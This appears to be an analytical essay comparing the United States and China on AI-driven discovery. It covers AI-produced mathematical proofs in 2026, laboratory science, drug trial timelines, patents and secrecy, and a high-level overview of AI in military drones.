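In mathematics, the companies with the best general AI models made most of the famous discoveries of 2026, and all of those companies are American. In the laboratory sciences, discoveries are less closely tied to having the best models. China publishes more leading research than the United States even though its best models are months behind, so a country can evidently lead in science without leading in AI. It is harder to say whether that will remain true.

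### Who proved what in 2026

Mathematics suits AI because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Many of the new proofs are in Lean, a language precise enough for software to check whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The best-known results arrived within about six months.

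| Date in 2026 | Result | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model |
| July 19 | Resolution of the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| September 8 | Solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI |
| October 6 | Papers on 372 open problems | OpenAI |
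| November 20 | Stronger solution to Navier-Stokes | Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University |
| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude |
| November 23 | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's Claude, then OpenAI |

Few people expected this pace. Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

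The public record is longer for the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 565 as solved and 652 as open in August. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports some results by developer. One team led by Google DeepMind solved four in January and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Another DeepMind team solved nine of the 353 it tried in May. OpenAI's internal models solved the unit distance problem that month and three others by August.

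*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the DeepMind team behind the May results also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which just alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, could repeat the Erdős successes, but it cost more on the hardest problems.

These counts leave out the people who did most of the early work. Quanta found that until OpenAI's result in May, most new solutions came from hobbyists and students using public models. Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, solved one with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January. Price gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the answer passed. That discovery counts as American when sorted by the model's developer, but might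 count as British if sorted by researcher. If an American company sells access to its best model, scientists in many countries can make discoveries with it.

Quanta's history mentions no Chinese developer. Chinese models' best-documented successes in mathematics are on competition problems, whose answers people already know. In November 2025 DeepSeek announced a model that reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, about four months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

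The absence of famous proofs by Chinese models is roughly what we would expect from the lag. If Chinese models are seven months behind, they would not match OpenAI's May model until December, and by then American models would already have solved many of the problems a model at that level could solve. The table therefore doesn't show that Chinese models can't do research mathematics.

### How Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP

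The last result in the table concerns two ways to turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a larger grid, each product contains one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all possible products of this kind, and the determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted instead of added.

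The number of products grows very quickly, from six for a table with three rows to more than two quintillion for one with 20. The determinant has a shortcut, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. A computer can use this to turn everything below the diagonal into zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal, which takes only several thousand steps for 20 rows. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because subtracting rows changes its value. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that even with the best known method for the permanent, the work doubles with each added row, so 20 more rows mean about a million times more work.

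In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists that uses only addition and multiplication. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows, such as the cube or the hundredth power. A proof of the conjecture has to rule out every possible fast method, including ones that nobody has thought of.

In more than forty years, mathematicians had proved only that computing the permanent of a table with *m* rows takes at least about *m*² log *m* steps, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. Claude proved that the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *m*.

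Claude also wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into 73,000 lines of Lean. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The more famous question of whether P equals NP, which concerns ordinary computers, remains open.

This proof doesn't make computers faster, since it shows that a certain shortcut doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results either, but argued that some of the ideas would become useful once mathematicians understood them or AI models applied them (*The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026)). A country could therefore be far ahead in mathematical discovery for some time before it gained any wealth or weapons from its lead.

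### How much of the work AI did

Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at Coefficient Giving, has tried to measure AI's share of the important results. His *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls frontier AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Of the 300 problems ranked as most important, 95 were resolved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people alone, according to figures quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The same article says that mathematics made about 25 years of progress in six months.

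That is fifty times the normal pace, and five times the speedup Amodei expected when he wrote of a century of science in a decade. But it measures only solved problems. Mathematicians also want to understand why things are true, and they may need years to learn that from proofs AI produced in days.

OpenAI's October release shows that AI has become productive in mathematics but still fails often. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model tried about 4,000 problems and counts 722 papers on 372 of them. The papers fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Lean proofs, which a computer can check, accompanied 42 percent. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has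 a solution in fractions.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Any large Chinese AI company could afford that but would lack the model. The result on Riemann's zeta function in the same release was an exception and probably took far more computing.

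Progress on the Riemann hypothesis took a different mixture of human and machine work. The hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. A formula predicts roughly how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the prediction is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. In October, OpenAI's model proved a much weaker limit on the error, of roughly *x* to the power 7/8. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. For that value of *x*, ignoring some smaller factors, the weaker limit is around 100 trillion and the stronger one is around 100 million.

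Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis six weeks later. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Volunteers compiled the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, and ran it through several independent checking programs. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

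Claude proved VP ≠ VNP largely by itself, but it proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician who had thought about the problem since he was a student. It isn't clear how far either would have got alone. A country with slightly weaker models and better mathematicians might still have done well at this kind of joint work in 2026. That would become less likely if models produced more proofs largely by themselves, as Claude did with VP ≠ VNP.

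### Biology, materials and weather

General models are newer to the laboratory sciences. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which biologists usually use specialized software. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In laboratory tests across five targets, about 11 percent of the designs bound. Specialized software still supplied sequences and helped choose the candidates.

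A success rate of eleven percent is useful because a laboratory can test a hundred designs and expect about eleven to work. Specialized software may do better. In 2025 the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reported that on most of the targets it tried, roughly a fifth or more of the proteins its PXDesign system designed bound tightly. The two companies' success rates aren't directly comparable, because they used different targets and different standards for binding. Still, ByteDance evidently didn't need the world's best general model to design proteins well.

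The most celebrated AI system in biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is also specialized. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chinese researchers have succeeded with similar methods. In 2024 a team from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba Cloud, with foreign colleagues, trained a model to recognize an enzyme that RNA viruses use to copy themselves. They ran it on genetic material from 10,487 samples, many from soil and water, and found signs of 161,979 species of virus, most of them new to science.

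In materials science, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported in 2023 that its robot chemist had used Martian meteorites to make a catalyst for producing oxygen. The robot analyzed the rocks, tested some mixtures, and used the results to train a model that predicted the best of more than 3.7 million possible formulas. Google DeepMind worked on a larger scale the same year, predicting 380,000 new stable crystals, but predicting that a crystal is stable is much easier than making a useful material from it.

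Huawei's Pangu-Weather is probably the best Chinese example, because meteorologists can compare its forecasts directly with those of a leading conventional system. Huawei trained it on 39 years of weather records. In tests on 88 tropical cyclones from 2018, its three-day forecasts missed the storm's center by an average of 120 kilometers, compared with 162 kilometers for Europe's main forecasting center. Google DeepMind published a similarly strong system a few months later.

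Each of Pangu's models took about 16 days to train on 192 chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. Training a frontier model takes vastly more computing. China's shortage of advanced chips is therefore a much smaller handicap for this kind of science, where good data and knowledge of the field matter more.

These Chinese results all came before 2026, so they can't show how Chinese specialized models compare with today's best general ones. A general model can also learn to use specialized ones, as GPT-6 did in OpenAI's protein work. If using specialized models this way becomes the usual way to do science, the leader in general models might gain an advantage in fields where it now has little, especially since many specialized models are free to download.

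### China's lead in published science

China's position in science as a whole is much stronger than its position in AI models. The Nature Index counts articles in about 145 respected journals of natural and health science and divides the credit for each article among its authors. In the 2025 edition, which covers articles from 2024, China scored 32,122 and the United States 22,083. Eight of the ten highest-ranked institutions were Chinese.

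The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, gets a similar result by counting only the most-cited tenth of papers on important technologies. From 2003 to 2007, the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies and China in three. From 2019 to 2023, China led in 57 and the United States in seven. The institute expanded its tracker to 74 technologies in December 2025 and found that China led in 66.

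Counts of papers have serious limitations. Researchers often cite others in their own country, which can make a large scientific community look more influential than it is. The Nature Index gives a minor paper in a journal it tracks as much credit as a great one. OpenAI posted its October papers online, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof as computer code, so the index would have counted neither. As more AI discoveries appear this way, the index could miss much of what American companies achieve.

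Good research also doesn't guarantee good products. The Australian tracker puts China well ahead in research on advanced aircraft engines, but the Gillis found China struggling to build them. The research may still be a sign that better Chinese engines are coming.

Even with these reservations, China's rise is good evidence that a country can become a scientific power without the best AI, but much weaker evidence that it can remain one. The rankings cover 2019 to 2023, ending a year after ChatGPT's release. AI models could not do research on their own then, so the rankings mostly reflect universities, money and the number of scientists. A country can also lose a scientific lead, as Germany did after 1914.

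### The Genesis Mission and AI Plus

Both governments are trying to use AI to speed up science. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models and robotic laboratories, and to apply them to a list of national challenges. The department soon signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so that government scientists could use some of the world's best models.

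China's AI Plus program is broader. The State Council's plan of August 2025 puts science first among six areas of work. It calls for AI models built for science, AI upgrades to major research facilities, and wider sharing of good scientific data. The American program concentrates resources in existing government-run laboratories, while AI Plus also presses universities, companies and local governments to adopt AI. Each approach fits its country's strengths, although American universities could benefit from the Chinese approach and Chinese laboratories would welcome better models.

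The American goal is to double the productivity of research within a decade. Suppose AI achieves this in both countries, but China is seven months behind throughout. At any moment, the United States would get about 4 percent more from AI than China would. That would make little difference to the Nature Index, where China is 45 percent ahead.

If AI instead doubled research productivity every year, a seven-month lead would raise a country's research output by about 50 percent, just enough for the United States to overtake China. If China had the seven-month lead, it would produce about 2.2 times as much as the United States. Both estimates assume that scientists put each new model to full use as soon as it appears, and that doubling productivity doubles results. Productivity may already be growing this fast in mathematics, but not in most of science, partly because experiments and clinical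 trials take time.

### When two laboratories find the same thing

OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and OpenAI's comes with about 440,000 lines of Lean code. So OpenAI had presumably done most of the work before it saw Anthropic's paper, then hurried to publish. Publication times can therefore make two discoveries look closer together than they were. Still, OpenAI would probably have published its proof at about the same time if Anthropic had never tried.

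Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts a similar case from September, when OpenAI announced its solution to Navier-Stokes hours after Buckmaster described the progress he and Alpöge had made. This is weaker evidence of independent discovery, since Buckmaster had been in contact with OpenAI, and Williams mentions allegations that the company bullied the two mathematicians. Alpöge was also not the only person working on the Riemann hypothesis. Hours after he announced his proof, another mathematician made public a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft.

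These cases are strong evidence against the idea that one company will make all the discoveries. They are weaker evidence about whether one country will, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American. No Chinese company has yet published a result of this kind within days of an American one, and a company several months behind would be unlikely to.

But a long list of first discoveries can also exaggerate how far ahead a country is. Suppose 100 problems each become solvable once AI reaches a certain level of ability. A country that reaches every level one day early could solve all 100 first, the same score it would get with a three-year lead. The value of being first depends on how long the other country has to wait, which the score doesn't measure. In practice, the follower would solve some problems first, through luck or by trying ones the leader ignored. OpenAI's model failed on about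 nine-tenths of the problems it tried in October, so many discoveries remain to be made.

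## From discovery to use: experiments, trials and keeping results secret

A mathematical proof is finished once a computer has checked it, but a new drug needs years of tests in people before doctors can prescribe it. The country with the best AI could therefore be far ahead in finding promising ideas but only slightly ahead in using them. It might also have to share the benefits, because it is hard to sell a product without revealing something about how it works.

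### How much one faster step helps

Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the gain when only part of a project gets faster. If a share *f* of the work speeds up *s* times and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a drug normally takes ten years to develop, and AI can speed up only the three years spent finding and designing it. The leading country's AI does this part ten times faster, and the follower's does it five times faster. The leader then needs 7.3 years and the follower 7.6, so a twofold lead in AI becomes an advantage of about 4 percent, or less than four months.

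In mathematics, AI can do nearly all the work. If it speeds up 99 percent of a project, the leader works about 9.2 times faster and the follower about 4.8 times faster, so the leader keeps almost all of its twofold lead.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Leader's overall speedup | Follower's overall speedup | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.32 | 4% |
| 70% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 19% |
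| 90% | 5.3 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 4.8 | 91% |

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will speed up fields most where researchers can check results quickly, starting with mathematics and theoretical computer science. Engineering has the same problem as medicine. In a chip design example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), AI writes candidate designs 20 times faster, but writing them was only a fifth of the work, so the whole project becomes 1.24 times faster.

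The formula leaves out some of what better AI can do. In it, each step starts only after the one before has finished, but a company can start building a factory while a trial is still running. It also covers only how long one project takes, not how many projects a country can run or how many succeed. If a tenth of the drugs entering trials now reach patients and better AI raised this to a fifth, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs without any finishing sooner.

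### Rentosertib's eleven years

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. According to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026), it is the first drug developed with AI in both ways to reach Phase 3, the large trials normally required for approval.

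Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had given the drug to the first Phase 3 patient. It hopes to win approval in about four years. The later dates below are the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies the target protein |
| About 18 months after the search began | It has a drug candidate |
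| About 30 months after the search began | It completes the first safety tests in people |
| September 2026 | First patient in the Phase 3 trial |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins |
| December 2029 | First results |
| March 2030 | Application for approval |
| September 2030 | Approval |

On this schedule the drug will take almost eleven years, including about 18 months to find the candidate. Insilico Medicine says that early stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. With conventional methods the whole project would have taken roughly 12 to 13 years, so AI made it 1.1 to 1.2 times faster. The early stage would have been 21 to 30 percent of the conventional schedule, so the 30 percent in the first example is fairly realistic.

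Insilico began this work before today's frontier models existed, and a newer model might find a candidate much faster. But Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Even if AI found the molecule in one day, the rest of the schedule would still take more than nine years.

The later stages take so long partly because most drugs fail them. In an earlier trial, 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while 17 patients on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but groups that small can differ by chance. The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for a year each.

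### Whether AI can speed up the trials

Better AI would be a bigger advantage if it could also shorten testing. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. Models might predict how the body absorbs a drug, whether it is toxic and which doses to try, and these predictions could replace some animal tests. A "synthetic control arm" would use data on other patients to stand in for some of the people who would otherwise get a placebo.

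Amodei also expects AI to find drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But trials must also be large enough to detect side effects. If none of 300 people taking a drug has a particular side effect, the side effect's true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, compared with about 4 percent if only 75 people took the drug.

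Recruitment may be easier to speed up. Insilico allows 26 months to enroll its 320 patients at about 50 hospitals, or roughly one patient per hospital every four months. *Agentic Economies* suggests that AI could search medical records for suitable patients. Halving the enrollment time would save 13 months, nearly as long as Insilico took to find the drug.

The year of treatment is harder to shorten. Amodei proposes more use of surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that change sooner than the outcome patients care about. These can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. AI may help find better surrogates, but researchers would still need long trials to learn which ones to trust.

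So far, there is some evidence that AI improves the drugs that enter trials, but little that it makes the trials faster. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared drugs that small companies developed with and without AI. Of the drugs developed with AI, 75 percent passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the rate for the other drugs. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, which looks for early signs that a drug works. The sample was small. Across the industry, development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade.

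Simulated trials are also at an early stage. Li Haiyan, who directs the clinical trials institute at Peking University Third Hospital, told 吴 (2026), in *北医三院李海燕：我国药物临床试验总量居全球首位 新兴赛道跻身第一梯队*, that nobody can yet say how much time or money they will save. Li thinks simulated trials need reliable data, enough computing power and regulators willing to accept the results. Better AI would help with only some of these needs.

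Laboratory experiments are easier to automate than human trials. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) forecasts that discovery could become up to 100 times faster when AI designs experiments and robots run them without waiting for people. Existing robot laboratories are far from that. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, attempted 58 new materials in 17 days and reported making 41 of them. Other chemists later argued that it had made no new materials, partly because its software had misread the measurements.

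At the A-Lab's pace, a single laboratory would need about 300 years to try to make all 380,000 crystals that Google DeepMind predicted. A better model might save most of that time by choosing the most promising ones, but a country with ten such laboratories would still try those ten times faster than a country with one.

### Trials, laboratories and factories in the two countries

China overtook the United States in early-stage (Phase 1) clinical trials in 2021, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services. In 2024, China also passed the United States in total registered trials, with more than 7,100, or 39 percent of the world's total.

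The table shows each country's share of new Phase 1 trials, which Verst (2026) gave in testimony to Congress for the clinical research company IQVIA. It also includes durations from Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* and Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), and Li's figures for first-in-class drugs, which work in a way no earlier drug does.

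| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Phase 1 trial starts, 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| Preparation in early development | 220 days | 380 days |
| Average time for a Phase 1 trial | 7 months | 17 months or more |
| Share of first-in-class drugs in development | 34% | 38% |

Recruitment for late-stage trials is also two to five times faster in China than in the United States and Europe, according to a McKinsey estimate in 凤凰网's *欧企着急* (2026). Differences this large can outweigh better AI. In the ten-year example, the leader's twofold advantage in AI put it less than four months ahead, which the follower could make up by saving just over two weeks in every year of testing. If China had both better AI and faster trials, the two advantages would add up.

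But counts of early trials make China look stronger than it is. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) finds that the United States still leads in Phases 2 and 3. Li says that most of China's first-in-class drugs combine known targets in new ways, and only about 7 percent have entirely new targets. The trend may also have changed. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that companies based in China started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024, while American companies started more.

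Much of the American delay comes before a trial begins. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review an application to test a drug in people, about the same as its Chinese counterpart. But companies take an average of 380 days to go from requesting a preliminary meeting to submitting the application, often because they are unsure what data the agency wants. Ethics reviews and contract negotiations can then take up to another 13 months. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services estimates that its reforms could halve the time American trials take. That seems optimistic, but clearer rules could plausibly do more for American medicine in the next few years than a slightly better AI model. AI could also help with the preparation, much of which is planning and paperwork.

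A country can also use its rival's hospitals. Verst told Congress that a growing number of companies run their first human trials in China or Australia to get early results before coming to the United States. The American AI leader could do the same, unless either government stopped it. Insilico is hard to assign to one country because it lists its shares in Hong Kong, issues announcements from Massachusetts and runs its Phase 3 trial from a hospital in Beijing.

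Good counts of automated laboratories are harder to find. The United States is connecting its national laboratories to frontier models through the Genesis Mission, and China has working robot chemists, but a few well-known projects are weak evidence of total capacity. Factory robot installations are a rough guide to which country could build many such laboratories. China installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than half of the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Laboratory equipment is more specialized, so the American disadvantage there is probably smaller.

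Solar power shows how much manufacturing can matter after a discovery. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in New Jersey in 1954, but China now has at least 80 percent of the production capacity in the solar supply chain. China also makes about three-quarters of the world's electric cars. Those industries took decades to build. An AI leader hoping to move faster would still need to build factories, which takes far longer than seven months.

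### Who benefits from a discovery

William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the total benefits of their innovations. He compared productivity gains with changes in profits and prices, using data on American businesses from 1948 to 2001. Companies captured about 7 percent of the gains from an innovation at first, and this share then shrank by roughly a fifth each year as competitors caught up. Most of the benefit went to customers through lower prices.

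This figure measures what companies keep. Their country keeps much more, because many of the customers who got the other 97.8 percent were Americans. The figure is also an average over the whole economy, so a company with a strong drug patent may keep much more. And it covers only commercial benefits, so it could leave out much of what a better radar is worth to an air force.

Suppose a company keeps 2.2 percent of the gains from its discovery, and the rest of the gains spread to every country in proportion to its economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about 17 percent. If the company were American, the United States would get about 27 percent of the total gains and China 17. If it were Chinese, the figures would be 24 and 19. Under these assumptions, it matters little which country makes the discovery. But this result depends heavily on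 discoveries spreading, which a country that wanted to dominate its rival would try to prevent.

AlphaFold is a good example of a discovery that spread. In 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and about 350,000 predicted protein structures, including nearly every protein in the human body. A year later it expanded the collection to more than 200 million structures, covering almost all known proteins, and made them free for anyone to use, including companies. Chinese biologists could look up a structure as easily as American biologists could. By the time of the 2024 Nobel Prize, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold.

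Sharing data also made AlphaFold possible. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists in many countries had worked out by experiment and placed in a public database. If each country had kept its structures secret, perhaps none would have had enough data to train such a model.

DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins interact with drugs, more tightly. In 2024 it first offered the model only through a website that limited its use, and later released the code for noncommercial use. But DeepMind had published a detailed paper on the method, and within about a year ByteDance had built its own version and made it free even for companies. A developer that wants to keep an advantage evidently has to withhold the method as well as the code.

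Companies often prefer selling a discovery abroad to keeping it at home. The German company Bayer recently agreed to pay China's Hansoh Pharma $150 million for the rights to an experimental cancer drug outside China, plus up to $3.1 billion if the drug meets certain goals, according to People's Daily Online's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026). HHS says global companies spent more than $137 billion on licensing Chinese drugs in 2025. If that total includes payments that depend on future success, as totals for such deals often do, much less has been paid so far. Either way, Chinese companies profit from these discoveries and foreign patients get the drugs.

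### Patents and copying

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor has to explain how it works. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months, so rivals can study the invention long before they are allowed to sell it.

The patent system rewards small leads. If two companies independently find the same molecule, the first to apply normally gets the patent, even if it was only a day ahead. A country whose AI was a few months better could therefore claim a large share of the valuable molecules in some field. But an applicant has to show that a molecule is useful, which may take experiments. A person must also have made a real contribution to the invention, because American courts have ruled that an AI system can't be an inventor.

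Patents also depend on other countries' cooperation. An American company needs a Chinese patent to stop a competitor from selling its drug in China, and the Chinese government could refuse to enforce that patent. In peacetime China has good reason to respect foreign patents, because its own companies want protection abroad. In a war neither side would stop making a useful weapon just because the other held the patent.

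Without a patent, an innovator has to hope that rivals can't work out the secret from the product. Chemists can usually determine a drug's structure from a pill. Once Insilico had published its target protein, other companies could look for different molecules that act on it. Manufacturing methods are harder to copy, as the Gillis found when they studied jet engines and submarine propellers.

Keeping a drug secret is also nearly impossible because regulators and doctors need to know what patients are taking. A government could more easily hide a new material or a method of breaking codes, since it might be the only customer. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to publish a patent application that could harm national security, and thousands of these orders are in force.

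### When secrecy worked

Stealth aircraft are probably the best case of successful secrecy, although their design relied on research that the Soviet Union had not kept secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had the work translated in 1971. A few years later, before the Soviet Union had put the method to use, Lockheed engineers used it to design an aircraft that reflected very little radar.

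The United States was more careful. Its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, flew in 1981, but the government didn't admit it existed until 1988. In 1991, F-117s bombed Baghdad in the Gulf War. Yugoslav forces shot one down in 1999, and foreign engineers may have learned something from the wreckage, but China's first stealth fighter didn't fly until 2011. Secrecy delayed rivals, but the difficulty of building such aircraft probably delayed them for much longer.

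A secret can be less valuable when using it requires no industry, even if nobody leaks it. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept the discovery secret until 1997, but American researchers independently found the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1977, so GCHQ's lead lasted only a few years.

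AI could make such leads shorter still. If a Chinese model matches an American one's ability after seven months, it may be able to make the same discovery, as long as someone thinks to ask. Knowing that a result exists would also help a rival, by showing that the search is worth funding. But AI systems doing research could keep some secrets better than people do. GCHQ's mathematicians made little use of their discovery at the time, while a leading country might have thousands of AI agents build on a secret result inside a guarded data center. By the time the follower found the first result seven months later, the leader might have used it to find many more.

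If a government kept results secret, scientists outside the data center couldn't check or improve them, and companies couldn't sell products that revealed them. The government would most likely accept those limits for a few military discoveries. But if it kept scientific results in general secret, it would give up much of the medical and economic benefit that made leading in AI worthwhile.

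## What frontier AI adds to autonomous weapons

The AI that guides most drones today is small enough to run on a chip inside the drone. Armed forces use frontier models mainly at headquarters, to summarize intelligence and help officers plan. A lead in frontier models is therefore a poor guide to whose drones hit their targets now, but it may be a better guide to whose will improve fastest, because frontier models can help engineers write drone software.

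### Four layers of military autonomy

Military uses of AI differ in how quickly the software has to react and how much computing it needs.

| Layer | What the software does | Where it usually runs | Use for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing and following a target | Finds a vehicle or person in a video image and steers toward it | On the drone | Little during flight |
| Navigating under jamming | Works out the drone's position without satellite signals | On the drone | Little during flight |
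| Coordinating many vehicles | Divides up targets and routes, and adjusts when drones are lost | On the drones and at a control station | Some, mostly before launch |
| Planning at headquarters | Combines intelligence, proposes targets and assigns weapons | In a data center | Substantial |

Recognition and navigation software often work together, as Ukraine's defense ministry describes in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The drone's computer compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land below with stored satellite images to find its way without GPS. Near the target, the computer takes over the steering from the pilot, after which jamming the pilot's radio no longer stops the drone.

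A frontier model would be far too large to run on a drone's onboard computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and needs some 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. The small Nvidia computers common in drones have at most 64 gigabytes and use no more than about 60 watts, while a server for large models can use 10,000. A drone could send its video to a data center instead, but at 100 kilometers an hour it would fly more than 80 meters while waiting three seconds for an answer. It would also need the radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

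Much of the work of coordinating drones is ordinary computing that doesn't require a very capable model. There are more than two quintillion ways to pair 20 drones with 20 targets, but given the value of each pairing, an algorithm from the 1950s can find the best one almost instantly. Coordination gets much harder when jamming cuts the drones off from one another and each has to estimate what the others are doing. By September 2025, Ukrainian forces had reportedly used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with only three drones. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expects much more capable swarms by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

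Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons under the American definition, because a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise found that people still controlled most military AI in Ukraine.

### What AI guidance has achieved in Ukraine

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew short-range attack drones in Ukraine in late 2024 and early 2025. He reported that 43 percent of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that AI has since largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay, because the drone can finish its attack after the pilot loses contact.

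The claimed benefits of AI are large, but the claims come mostly from people with something to sell. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law offers a guidance module for about $50 that is supposed to make a drone up to four times as likely to hit its target. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter, reportedly scores direct hits more than 70 percent of the time. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised success rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison with the same pilots, targets and jamming. Success rates also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt, as Jajcay's two figures show.

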